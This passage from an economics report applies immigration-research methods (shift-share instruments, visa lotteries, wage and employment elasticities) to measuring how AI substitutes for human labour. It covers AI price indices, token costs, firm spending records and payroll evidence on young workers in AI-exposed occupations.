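If α is 0.3 and the capital stock is constant, a 10% inflow of workers would normally lower wages by 3%. But if the inflow leads firms to return 1% of all tasks to people, α falls to 0.29 and wages fall by only 1.6%. A small wage effect in a natural experiment may therefore reflect changes in technology rather than close substitution between groups of workers. An elasticity estimated while technology is adjusting is still useful for predicting wages, but it can't be read as the σ of a fixed CES formula.

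### Predicting arrivals from earlier settlement

Boatlifts are rare, so most studies of regions rely on a shift-share instrument. Immigrants tend to settle where people from their country already live, which makes it possible to predict where new arrivals will go without looking at current wages. Caiumi and Peri's version predicts the number of immigrants in each skill cell. The original version, which Altonji and Card introduced in 1991 and Card later refined, predicts it for each region:

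predicted inflow = sum over countries of origin of (immigrants from that country per native worker in the region, in an early year) × (later growth in the number of immigrants from that country nationwide)

The first factor is the share and the second is the shift. Suppose the number of Mexican workers in the country grows by 20% and the number of Indian workers doubles. Two regions started with the same number of immigrants but a different mix:

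| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican workers per 100 natives, early year | 10 | 1 |
| Indian workers per 100 natives, early year | 1 | 10 |
| Predicted new arrivals per 100 natives | 3.0 | 10.2 |

The researcher then checks how well the prediction matches actual arrivals and compares wage growth between the regions. If region B actually receives 6 more immigrants per 100 natives than region A, and its wages grow by 1 percentage point less, each additional immigrant per 100 natives lowers wages by about 0.17%.

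This works under either of two known conditions, both of which Dustmann and Schönberg explain. One, from Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), is that the shares are unrelated to anything else that later changes wages. In the example, this condition fails if Indian engineers settled in region B because of its software firms and those firms are still growing decades later. Using older shares helps only if local booms fade. A researcher can test the condition by finding which countries of origin affect the estimate most and checking whether early settlement from those countries correlates with other features of the regions.

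Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2022) allow the shares to be related to local conditions, as long as the national shifts are as good as random and there are enough of them for the errors from each country of origin to average out. The researcher also has to control for the region's total immigrant share, so that only the mix of origins matters. In the example, both regions start with 11 immigrants per 100 natives. Dustmann and Schönberg doubt that immigration provides enough separate shifts where one group dominates the inflow, as Mexicans did in the United States. An instrument for AI would have a similar weakness, because a few companies' releases drive adoption everywhere.

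David Jaeger, Joakim Ruist and Jan Stuhler raised a different objection in 2018. The same cities attract immigrants decade after decade, so a prediction of today's arrivals also predicts the arrivals of ten years ago, to which the city may still be adjusting. Suppose a 10% inflow lowers wages by 3% in the decade it happens, and new investment raises them by 3% in the next. In a city that receives 10% more workers every decade, the new inflow then lowers wages by 3% while the recovery from the previous one raises them by 3%. The regression shows no effect, even though each inflow lowered wages for years.

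Their remedy is to predict the current and previous inflows separately and include both in the regression. This requires a period in which immigrants' countries of origin changed, since otherwise the two predictions are nearly identical. Caiumi and Peri address the same concern by showing that their instrument for arrivals after 2000 is unrelated to wage and employment trends before 2000.

### Visa lotteries

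Lotteries come closest to a true experiment. US firms apply for H-1B visas to hire skilled foreign workers, and in years with too many applications the government picks the winners at random. Winning and losing firms should be alike on average before the lottery, so a later difference between them is due to the visa.

Studies of visa lotteries have produced conflicting results. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022) found significant declines in native employment at firms that won. Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2024) used a similar design and found little effect. Studies of H-2B visas, which are for less skilled workers, report that firms produce more and that native employment hardly changes. Dustmann and Schönberg, who review all of these studies, caution that lottery studies measure the effect on a firm, which may be quite different from the effect on the labor market.

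Two software firms might compete for the same clients, each with 20 native engineers. If one wins five visas and uses the extra staff to take a contract from the other, the other may lay off four natives. The winner would then have 20 native engineers and the loser 16, so comparing them would suggest that the visas saved four native jobs, when they actually eliminated four. The comparison can also overstate job losses if other firms quickly hire the natives who leave the winning firm.

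Researchers also learn little about wages from lotteries. In a competitive market, a single firm pays the going rate whether it wins or not, so winning would not change its wages even if the visa program as a whole lowered pay for everyone. Without a wage response, researchers have no relative price from which to calculate an elasticity. Comparing firms that buy AI with firms that don't has the same problem.

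### Which designs yield an elasticity

Whether an estimate is a total or a partial effect depends on what the researcher compares. Comparing the average native wage in a region that receives an inflow with the average in other regions gives a total effect. Comparing skill groups within each region gives a partial effect, as in the national skill-cell regressions, because everything that affects the whole region cancels out.

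Suppose an inflow adds 10% to the number of less skilled workers in a region and 2% to the number of skilled workers. Compared with regions that had no inflow, wages fall by 3% for less skilled workers and 1% for skilled workers. The partial effect is the 2-point relative fall in wages divided by the 8-point relative inflow, or −0.25. It would also be −0.25 if wages had risen by 1% for less skilled workers and 3% for skilled workers, even though both groups would have gained.

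The partial effect is what reveals the elasticity of substitution between the two skill groups, but natives' decisions about work get in the way. Let η be the percentage change in natives' employment when their wage changes by 1%. Dustmann and Schönberg show that

partial wage effect = −(1/σ) / (1 + η/σ)

A partial effect of −0.25 implies that σ is 4 if natives keep working the same hours (η = 0), 3 if η is 1, and 2 if η is 2. When wages fall, some natives leave, which limits the fall and makes the groups look like closer substitutes than they are. A researcher therefore needs to measure employment as well as wages.

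The total effect on the average wage contains no elasticity of substitution between skill groups. It depends on η and on the inverse labor demand elasticity, φ, which is the percentage change in the average wage when the workforce grows by 1%:

total wage effect = φ / (1 − φη)

If φ is −0.3, a 10% inflow lowers wages by 3% when η is zero. When η is 7, it lowers wages by only 1% but lowers native employment by almost 7%. A study that measured only wages could therefore wrongly conclude that the region had absorbed the newcomers easily.

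| Design | Effect it recovers | Elasticity it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Average native wages, compared across regions | Total effect | Labor demand, if employment data are available |
| Wages of each skill group, compared across regions | Total effect on each group | Between skill groups, from the differences among them |
| Skill groups compared within regions | Partial effect | Between skill groups |
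| Winners and losers of a visa lottery | Effect on the firm | None without a model of the whole market |

The second design produced one of the lowest elasticities of substitution in this literature. Dustmann, Frattini and Preston (2013) ranked workers in the United Kingdom by wage instead of schooling, which avoids most of the problem of downgrading, where immigrants work below their qualifications. Wages fell at the bottom of the distribution, where immigrants were concentrated, and rose further up. This pattern implies an elasticity of 0.6 between workers at different wage levels, while most studies that compare education groups within regions imply more than 4. Downgrading probably explains part of this gap.

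In all of these designs, the researcher must also record what newcomers earn to measure how easily they replace natives of the same skill. For AI, that means recording its price.

### Fewer hires and a hidden fall in wages

After the Iron Curtain fell, Germany allowed Czech workers to commute to jobs in its border towns. They still lived at home and probably spent much of their pay there, so they added to the local labor supply without adding much to local demand. Dustmann, Otten, Schönberg and Stuhler (2024) tracked individual German workers through this episode to see who lost work and how.

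Dustmann and Schönberg report that native employment fell by 0.87% after three years for each percentage point that the inflow added to local employment. Employment in a town can fall because people lose their jobs and stop working (displacement), because they take jobs elsewhere (relocation), or because fewer people start jobs there (crowding out). Here, most of the fall was crowding out. Displacement was small and, in every year but 1993, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

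Suppose 1,000 natives have jobs in a town. In a normal three-year period, 150 of them leave and 150 others start. After an inflow of 10 commuters, 151 leave and only 142 start, so native employment drops to 991. A survey that asked the original 1,000 workers whether they had lost their jobs would detect at most one extra departure and would miss the eight fewer hires.

Michaillat collected estimates from 11 episodes of migration and calculated that 100 new arrivals left 37 local workers unemployed on average. For the Czech commuters, the figure is 66 to 77. Most of those people were job seekers whom local firms would otherwise have hired, rather than workers who had lost a job, and some might have come from other towns. Michaillat's model suggests that 100 arrivals leave 33 locals unemployed in a balanced labor market, 49 when there are half as many vacancies per job seeker, and 20 when there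 are twice as many. An estimate made in a recession may therefore not hold in a boom.

Average native wages in the German border towns barely changed. But among people who stayed employed in the same area, wages fell by 0.19% after three years and 0.24% after five for each percentage point of immigration. The average didn't show this because employment fell most among less productive workers, who earn less. Suppose five workers earn €100 a day and five earn €60, an average of €80. If everyone's pay falls by 2% and one of the lower-paid workers leaves and is not replaced, the average among the remaining nine rises to €80.58.

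This is composition bias, and following the same people over time removes most of it. Researchers who did this in Norway and France also found larger wage losses than simple averages had shown. But the method leaves out people who were never hired, and most of the harm in the border towns fell on them.

Even with good data on wages and employment, the estimated elasticity can be unstable. An earlier study of the commuters found that each percentage point of immigration lowered native wages by 0.134% and native employment by 0.926%. Total employment therefore grew by only 0.074%, and dividing the wage change by this growth gives an elasticity, φ, of −1.8. In the standard model with a Cobb-Douglas production function, φ can't be below −1. If native employment had instead fallen by 0.8%, φ would be −0.67, so the estimated fall in employment is more trustworthy than the elasticity calculated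 from it.

### Effects that spread to other regions

Borjas has long objected to comparing regions at all, because workers and firms move. For example, suppose two cities have 1,000 workers each, a 10% larger workforce lowers wages by 3%, and one city receives 100 immigrants. If nobody moves, wages in that city fall by 3% relative to the other. If 50 of its workers move to the other city, both workforces grow by 5% and wages fall by 1.5% in both, so comparing the two cities shows no effect.

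Residents sometimes move away when new workers arrive. During the Great Depression, 19 residents left a US city for every 100 migrants who arrived from elsewhere in the country, according to a study that Michaillat cites. Card's population figures for Miami suggest that people can also adjust by not moving to a city that they otherwise would have. In the German border towns, few residents relocated, and lower hiring accounted for most of the adjustment. But some of the people who weren't hired would have come from other areas, and they added to the supply of labor where they stayed.

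Using larger regions reduces the problem, since more of the movement happens inside them. Borjas (2014) found that wage effects become more negative as the regions grow larger, as the objection predicts. Sampling error could produce the same pattern, because it biases estimates toward zero more in small regions. Using larger regions also leaves fewer observations to compare. Comparing national skill cells avoids the problem of movement between regions but recovers only partial effects, and Caiumi and Peri note that inferring national effects from local estimates requires further assumptions about how the effects spread. Comparing regions may be even harder for AI, because most employers can buy the same systems on the same day wherever they are.

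## Measuring the quantity, quality and price of AI work

No census records how much work AI does or what it costs, so researchers who apply the methods of immigration economics to AI have to construct both numbers. Borjas and Freeman faced half of this problem in 2019, when they included industrial robots and immigrants in the same regression.

### Robots and immigrants in one regression

Their model converts both groups into equivalent workers. Suppose each immigrant does the work of m existing workers and each robot does the work of r. Then M new immigrants and R new robots add mM + rR workers' worth of labor to an industry that employs L people. When the wage rises by 1%, the number of people willing to work there rises by s percent and employers' demand for labor falls by d percent. Supply and demand balance again after these changes:

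change in the wage = −(mM + rR) / [L × (s + d)]

change in existing workers' employment = s × (change in the wage)

A study of robots alone can't separate r from s and d. If the regression also includes immigrants, the robot and immigrant coefficients have the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second leaves r/m. If an immigrant is as productive as an existing worker, that ratio is the number of workers one robot replaces.

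The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, supplied the number of robots shipped to each US industry from 2004 to 2016. Data on employment and pay came from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, with 19.5 million observations of workers. Firms buy more robots where wages are high, so an ordinary regression understates the wage losses, as it does for immigrants. Borjas and Freeman therefore predicted robot shipments to each US industry from shipments to the same industry in Japan and Germany. For immigrants, they used a shift-share instrument with shares from 1970.

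The table gives the percentage change when robots or immigrants equal to 1% of an industry's workforce arrive. Standard errors are in brackets. The paper reports the effect of immigrants on total employment, so the table subtracts the immigrants themselves.

| | Robots | Immigrants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay of natives | −1.21 (0.35) | −0.39 (0.10) | 3.1 |
| Employment of existing workers | −2.48 (0.96) | −1.19 (0.58) | 2.1 |

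One robot therefore acts like two to three workers, but the ratios are imprecise. If the errors in the two wage coefficients are independent, the 95% range for the first ratio is about 0.8 to 5.4. The estimate of −1.19 also implies more displacement than the one-for-one maximum in the model when m is one, although given its standard error, the true displacement could be smaller.

The pattern across workers is more convincing because it is what one would expect from machines that weld and assemble. Robots lowered pay by 1.9% to 2.0% for people without a college degree and raised it by 1.1% for graduates. Pay also fell in the occupations that O*NET rates as most automated, but not measurably in the least automated ones.

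Borjas and Freeman list several weaknesses in the robot shipment data, which contain no prices and no information on what each robot can do. They estimated the stock of robots by adding up past shipments, which assumes that improvements in new robots exactly offset wear in old ones. The data also have no regional detail, so they assigned every state the same number of robots per worker in a given industry. About 90% of robots went to manufacturers, half of them to carmakers. The counts also exclude software.

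The model's main limitation for measuring substitution is that it assumes a robot always replaces the same number of workers. It therefore treats robots and workers as perfect substitutes and estimates only how many workers a robot replaces. Estimating an elasticity would require a series of robot prices, but the paper has only a dealer's figure of $100,000 to $150,000 for an installed system. From this figure, Borjas and Freeman calculate that a robot replacing two workers pays for itself in under two years.

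Ottaviano, Peri and Wright (2013), in *Immigration, offshoring, and American jobs*, had already extended the immigrant model by adding workers employed abroad as a third group. In their model, immigrants and natives do tasks at opposite ends of the range of complexity, and offshore workers do those in the middle. In the 2010 working-paper version, they tested the model on 58 manufacturing industries from 2000 to 2007. Immigration raised native employment on balance, while offshoring had no net effect on it but pushed natives toward work that involves more communication. Like AI, offshore workers do not appear in US household surveys or spend wages in American shops.

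### How AI differs from an inflow of workers

An immigrant's wage depends on how many others arrive, but AI suppliers post a price per token and sell customers as much as they want at that price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every supplier. It found that suppliers of closed models change a model's price in fewer than 5% of months.

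The amount of AI work can also grow far faster than any workforce. Traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, partly because OpenRouter itself became more popular.

This year's best model may do work with a million tokens that last year's could not do at all, whereas an hour of a bricklayer's time was much the same in 2000 as in 1990. On OpenRouter, a leading model typically loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from other companies, so a researcher who followed one model for several years would end up studying a product that hardly anyone still buys.

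Employers everywhere get access to a new model at the same time and at the same list price, so the price of AI relative to human labor varies between places mainly because wages vary.

### Turning the regression around

With AI as group 1 and people as group 2, the relative wage equation becomes

p/w = (θ₁/θ₂) × (A/H)^(−1/σ)

Here p is the price of a unit of AI work, w is the hourly wage, A is the amount of AI work and H is human hours. Because p is posted and employers choose A, it makes sense to solve for the quantities. Raising both sides to the power −σ, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

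log(A/H) = σ × log(θ₁/θ₂) + σ × log(w/p)

The researcher regresses relative quantity on relative price, and the slope is the elasticity of substitution itself, whereas the immigration regressions give its inverse.

In immigration studies, sampling error and other random errors in the data make the groups look like closer substitutes than they are. Swapping the two sides of the regression also reverses this bias, because random errors in the price then shrink the estimated elasticity and make AI look like a poorer substitute than it is.

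The equation works badly when AI and people are nearly perfect substitutes, because firms then switch all at once as the price passes a threshold. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so firms that buy no AI drop out of the regression unless the researcher separately models the decision to adopt. Dropping them loses much of the information about where the threshold is.

### The error from ignoring quality

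Suppose that in a year the price of a token halves and the amount of work each token does rises fivefold. The price of a unit of AI work then falls by 90%. If the true elasticity is 2 and wages and human hours stay the same, firms use 10², or 100, times as much AI work but only 20 times as many tokens.

A researcher who compares tokens with token prices divides log 20 by log 2 and gets an elasticity of 4.3, more than twice the true value. The other combinations of measures give different answers:

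| AI quantity measured in | Using the price per token | Using the price per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Units of work | 6.6 | 2.0 |

When both measures are in tokens, the general formula is

measured elasticity = σ + (σ − 1) × log(growth in work per token) / log(fall in token price)

with growth and fall both expressed as multiples, here 5 and 2. The error disappears when σ is exactly one. It changes direction below one, so a true elasticity of 0.5 appears as −0.7, as if firms bought less AI because it got cheaper.

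Spending data avoid half of the problem. A firm's AI bill is the same number whether one thinks of it as tokens times the token price or as work times the price of work. Subtracting log(w/p) from both sides of the regression gives

log(AI spending / wage bill) = constant + (σ − 1) × log(w/p)

In the example, the firm buys 100 times as much work at a tenth of the price, so its AI spending rises tenfold. Spending and the relative price change by the same factor, so the slope is 1 and σ is 2. A researcher with spending records therefore needs to know how fast the price of a unit of AI work is falling, but doesn't need to count the units.

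### How fast the price is falling

Statistical agencies often measure price changes with a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. This misses most AI progress, which comes when a company releases a better model at about the price of the old one. A hedonic index accounts for this progress by regressing prices on a measure of quality and calculating how the price of a given level of quality changes.

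In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compares the two methods using 21,024 list prices and a capability score estimated from benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40%. The decline came in jumps when new models appeared. Between January and July 2026, the hedonic index did not fall.

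Zhang and colleagues find a faster decline, 71% a year, on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They weight models by how many tokens customers buy and adjust for capability, speed and how much text a model can handle at once. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. Zhu, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing a given task has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023.

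The choice among these numbers matters a great deal. Suppose AI spending doubles in a year relative to the wage bill, wages stay constant, and the whole increase is a response to lower prices. The spending equation then gives these elasticities:

| Price series | Fall per year | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| The same models followed over time (Zhu) | 7% | 10.9 |
| Price at constant quality (Zhu) | 40% | 2.4 |
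| Price at constant quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | 1.6 |
| Cost of completing a task (Emberson and Roodman) | 92% | 1.3 |

The series cover different periods, so they should not agree exactly. But the 95% confidence interval around Zhu's hedonic estimate alone gives elasticities from 1.8 to 7.3.

The capability score is another source of uncertainty. Zhu found signs that six of the main benchmarks had leaked into the data companies use to train their models. Leaving out these benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but a price index also depends on how much better one model is than another. Under two of the three methods for handling measurement error, leaving them out lowered the estimated rate of price decline by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithms, a change about as large as the main estimate of 0.51.

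### From tokens to finished work

Employers want a finished report or a working program, and the number of tokens used to produce one varies widely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that an agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens on a programming task as a multi-turn chat about code does. Measuring the quantity of work in tokens would therefore count one agent task as about 1,200 such chats.

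List prices can be equally misleading. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which agents search scanned financial records, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol have the same list prices, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but an attempt cost $2.45 with Gemini and $0.62 with GPT. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has list prices twice as high, yet cost $1.56 per attempt. Most of the difference between Gemini and GPT came from input. Gemini used about 911,000 full-price input tokens per attempt, while GPT used about 4,000 and got nearly all of its input at the discount for text the supplier has already stored.

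Failed attempts also cost money. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which has agents write training tasks for other models, divides an agent's total bill by the number of usable tasks it produces. With a longer time limit, one agent spent 3.4 times as much and produced about three times as many usable tasks, so each still cost about $12. This figure excludes the cost of deciding which tasks are usable.

The cost of checking the work can be the largest part of its price. Say an agent charges $2 per attempt, half of its attempts are acceptable, and an employee who earns $40 an hour takes six minutes to check each attempt. *AlphaEval* (2026), which estimates what it would cost to have people do its benchmark tasks, multiplies US wages by 1.3 to cover benefits such as health insurance. On that basis, the employee costs $52 an hour and each check costs $5.20. An acceptable piece of work therefore costs ($2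 + $5.20)/0.5, or $14.40.

If the agent then becomes 90% cheaper, the price of acceptable work falls by only 25%, to $10.80. If the true elasticity is 2, the firm uses about 1.8 times as much AI work. A researcher who compares this increase with the 90% fall in the agent's price will report an elasticity of 0.25.

Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task but could not establish that the quality-adjusted price had fallen. Zhu had only one measurement of tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. A better series would require running the same tasks every few months and recording the full cost of each success, including the time people spend checking.

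### Where the data come from

No single source has everything the regression needs:

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' price lists | Price per token of each model | Negotiated discounts; tokens needed per task |
| OpenRouter | Tokens and prices by model and broad type of use | Large contracts; consumer apps; human hours |
| Company card and invoice records | Each firm's spending on AI and on outside workers | AI included in other software; the work done |
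| AI developers' usage reports | Share of conversations about each type of task | Employers; wages; human hours on the same task |
| Official business surveys | Whether a firm uses AI | How much it uses, and what it pays |

OpenRouter comes closest to a public record of both price and quantity. Zhang and colleagues report its traffic in twelve categories, and programming accounts for half of the classified tokens. Most of its customers are developers who can switch models by changing a line of text, so they probably respond to prices more than a hospital or a bank would.

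Usage reports are better for showing which tasks people give to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with its Claude models into O*NET tasks, so researchers can match them to occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list such conversations among the emerging avenues for research. A task's share of conversations can fall while the amount of AI work on it grows, so a researcher also needs the total. It is also hard to tell from a conversation whether the user would otherwise have paid someone to do the work.

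Official surveys have the best samples. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a broad range of firms whether they have recently used AI, so it also covers firms that haven't. But a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as one that has handed its customer service to AI agents. Surveys of capital spending ask for dollar amounts, but they miss AI that firms pay for by the token, because those payments don't count as investment.

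Even complete data on price and quantity would not identify the elasticity of substitution. OpenRouter's traffic grew almost 14,000-fold while the average price paid per token fell by about 39%. If wages and human hours had stayed constant, dividing the log increase in traffic by the log fall in price would give an elasticity of 19. But most of that growth surely came from better models and from new customers who would have arrived even at constant prices.

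Researchers therefore need price changes that are unrelated to demand, and these have been hard to find. The most promising candidate was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of two models around January 2025, at about a tenth of competitors' prices. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate how customers choose between AI models, but it did not work as a natural experiment. Established suppliers barely changed their prices in response, and the same calculation gave similar results for any other eight weeks in the data, so the estimate reflected lasting differences between cheap and expensive models. Zhang and colleagues also tried the cost of running models of similar size, which predicts price differences between models but not changes in the price of any one model.

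### Freelancers and AI on the same company account

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data on firms that buy both AI and human work. Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses, recorded what its customers spent from 2021 to 2025 on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on OpenAI and Anthropic. Freelance marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

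To connect the two trends, Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Firms that relied most on freelancers were the most exposed to AI, since they had the most to gain from it. By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed group had cut the share of its spending that went to freelancers by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed group, and had raised the share that went to AI by 0.8 points. Stevens reports that this group spent an additional $0.03 on AI for every $1 it cut from freelancers. The second most exposed group spent an additional $0.30 for every $1 cut, but that estimate is statistically significant only in the last quarter.

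The lower figure is not very exact. The rounded changes of 0.8 and 15 points imply about $0.05, and the paper's claim that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper implies $0.04 to $0.05. There are also reasons to think that all of these numbers are too low:

- The most exposed firms were already cutting back before ChatGPT. They spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022. If that decline would have continued anyway, AI replaced less freelance work than the calculation assumes.
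- The data include only two AI suppliers. Stevens left out Google, Microsoft and Meta because it was hard to separate their AI products from everything else they sell.
- Firms may have hired engineers or rented servers to make use of AI, and those costs do not count as AI spending here.
- Some firms bought a lot of freelance work in spring 2022 for a single project. Their spending would have dropped after it ended, with or without AI.

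Stevens works at Ramp, which helps companies manage their spending. Outside researchers would need access to the same records to check the results.

The $0.03 is the amount spent on AI for each dollar of freelance work it replaced. At that rate, $1 of AI replaced about $33 of freelance work, or a little over an hour at $30 an hour. At $0.30, $1 of AI replaced about seven minutes of work. If the estimates are right, the relative cost of AI was between 0.03 and 0.30 for the work that firms moved from freelancers to AI.

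The study does not measure an elasticity, because it doesn't relate spending to changes in AI's price. Two firms could each have replaced $100 of freelance work with $3 of AI. If AI then became another 10% cheaper, one firm might change nothing while the other replaced a further $20 of freelance work. The firms would have had the same rate of exchange before the price cut but very different elasticities. The rate is also an average over all the work that firms moved to AI. If AI and freelancers are imperfect substitutes, the last dollar spent on AI may have replaced far less than $33 of freelance work.

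### Computing power and AI researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ran the adapted regression on AI companies to test whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power in AI research. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They regressed the ratio of research computing power to staff on the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips, controlling for lasting differences between the companies.

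The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run on models of the latest size, because such experiments need more computing power as models get larger. They did this by adding the computing power used for training to the regression. The elasticity dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes experiments and researchers strong complements by this measure.

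The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. When an input's share of spending rises, the elasticity of substitution is above one if the input is getting cheaper relative to wages and below one if it is getting more expensive. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments on the largest models became more expensive. The same budgets therefore give an elasticity above one when computing is measured in calculations and below one when it is measured in experiments. The choice of unit determines the answer, as it does with tokens and finished work.

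Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, and they assumed that every company had always spent a third as much on research as on training. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second regression relies only on changes in staff. They also filled in many wages from job advertisements and salary websites. When they allowed for errors in the data, the standard error of the first estimate rose from 0.34 to 0.66. In any case, the computing power in their equation runs experiments for researchers rather than replacing them, and they assume that AI did none of the research itself before 2025.

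### Equipment in different occupations

*Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, 2023) is the best model for a future study of AI. It estimates how easily equipment and software replaced labor in nine groups of occupations from 1984 to 2015. National accounts show how much equipment the country has but not who uses it, so the paper lists each occupation's tools from official job descriptions and divides 24 types of equipment among 327 occupations accordingly. If an occupation's workers use 5% of all the computing tools in the economy, it gets 5% of the computers. The results closely match a survey that asked people whether they used a computer at work, with correlations of 0.9 in 1984 and 0.96 in 2003.

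They then regressed the ratio of equipment to labor on the ratio of wages to the cost of using equipment, with prices adjusted for quality. The elasticity of substitution averages 0.81 in high-skill occupations and 1.5 in the others. It is 0.65 for technicians and 2.18 for administrative workers. For the economy as a whole it is 0.88, so an economist with only national data would conclude that equipment and labor are complements and miss the occupations where they are clearly substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* assumes a value of 2 for AI, which is close to the estimate for administrative workers.

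An elasticity above one does not always mean fewer jobs, because demand for an occupation's output can grow as equipment gets cheaper. In their model, cheaper equipment reduces the demand for labor only in occupations where the elasticity exceeds 1.34, their estimate of how strongly buyers respond to the price of an occupation's output.

An AI version of this study could divide national AI spending among occupations using data on the tasks people give to AI. It could also deal with uniform prices the way Caunedo and colleagues did. Because equipment costs about the same everywhere, they used outside changes in the supply of workers instead of differences in price. For most occupations, they used the number of births 16 years earlier, which affects how many young people enter the labor market but has nothing to do with the current price of computers.

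Changes in technology are harder to account for. Suppose the ratio of AI to labor quadruples while AI's relative price halves. The elasticity of substitution could be 2, with no change in technology. It could also be 1, if the lower price doubled the ratio and new abilities doubled it again. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that researchers cannot distinguish such explanations using data on prices and quantities over time unless they make an assumption about how technology changes. Caunedo and colleagues assumed a constant rate of change within each occupation and had 32 years of data to estimate it from. Businesses have been buying language models on a large scale for only about four years, and the models' abilities have not improved at a constant rate.

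## Looking for substitution in payrolls, hiring and freelance markets

Ramp's card and invoice records, which show firms spending less on freelancers and more on AI, are unusual because they cover both kinds of spending. Most researchers have data only on workers, so they ask whether employment, hiring or pay has changed more in the kinds of work that AI can do than in other work.

These studies usually start from an exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. For the most widely used version, Tyna Eloundou and co-authors had GPT-4 rate tasks in the O*NET database. Researchers then combine the task ratings into one score for each occupation and compare occupations with high and low scores.

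### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. They follow a fixed set of these firms, with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the figures here come from the August 2026 update.

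Employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap.

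The 19% is a partial effect, because it compares one group of young workers with another. It would be the same if AI had also cut or raised employment of young people in every occupation by some common percentage. The comparison can also count the same person twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in another. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads the first to hire 10 fewer, all of whom find work in the second. The first now employs 90, which is 18% fewer than the second's 110, although total employment hasn't changed.

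The actual figures look much like this example. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP firms fell by only 1.9%, while it grew in every older age group. If both the exposed and the less exposed occupations would have grown by 10% without AI, these firms now employ about 11% fewer young people than they otherwise would have. If neither would have grown, and the less exposed occupations grew only by taking in people whom the exposed ones turned away, the shortfall is about 2%. The data cannot show which case is closer to the truth. Some young people may also have found jobs at firms outside the sample, as Brynjolfsson and co-authors note.

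Most of the gap comes from crowding out, as it did among Germans in the border towns that received Czech commuters. Hiring fell more in exposed occupations. Since 2022, young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoffs may still matter elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that exposed workers with college degrees have lost their jobs more often.

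Pay has barely responded. Average base pay, adjusted for inflation, has followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations. Composition bias could hide a fall in pay, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with older, better-paid workers. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and co-authors looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, but this happened at all ages, and the difference was small compared with the change in employment. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure.

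The check on new hires can miss a fall in pay. A firm that hires half as many beginners as before may choose the best applicants and pay them what it used to pay an average one. Average starting pay then stays the same even though any given applicant can expect less. The records also leave out bonuses, commissions and stock, which make up a larger share of pay in the most exposed occupations.

The result may also depend on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a figure not statistically different from zero. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most for education, health care and public administration,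 and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of that difference. The large relative decline in office-based industries is therefore fairly credible, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole US economy.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Anything else that has hurt young people in exposed occupations since 2022 could also have produced the gap. The table shows how the estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when Brynjolfsson and co-authors control for other characteristics of occupations. The estimates are based on firms they could follow back to 2018.

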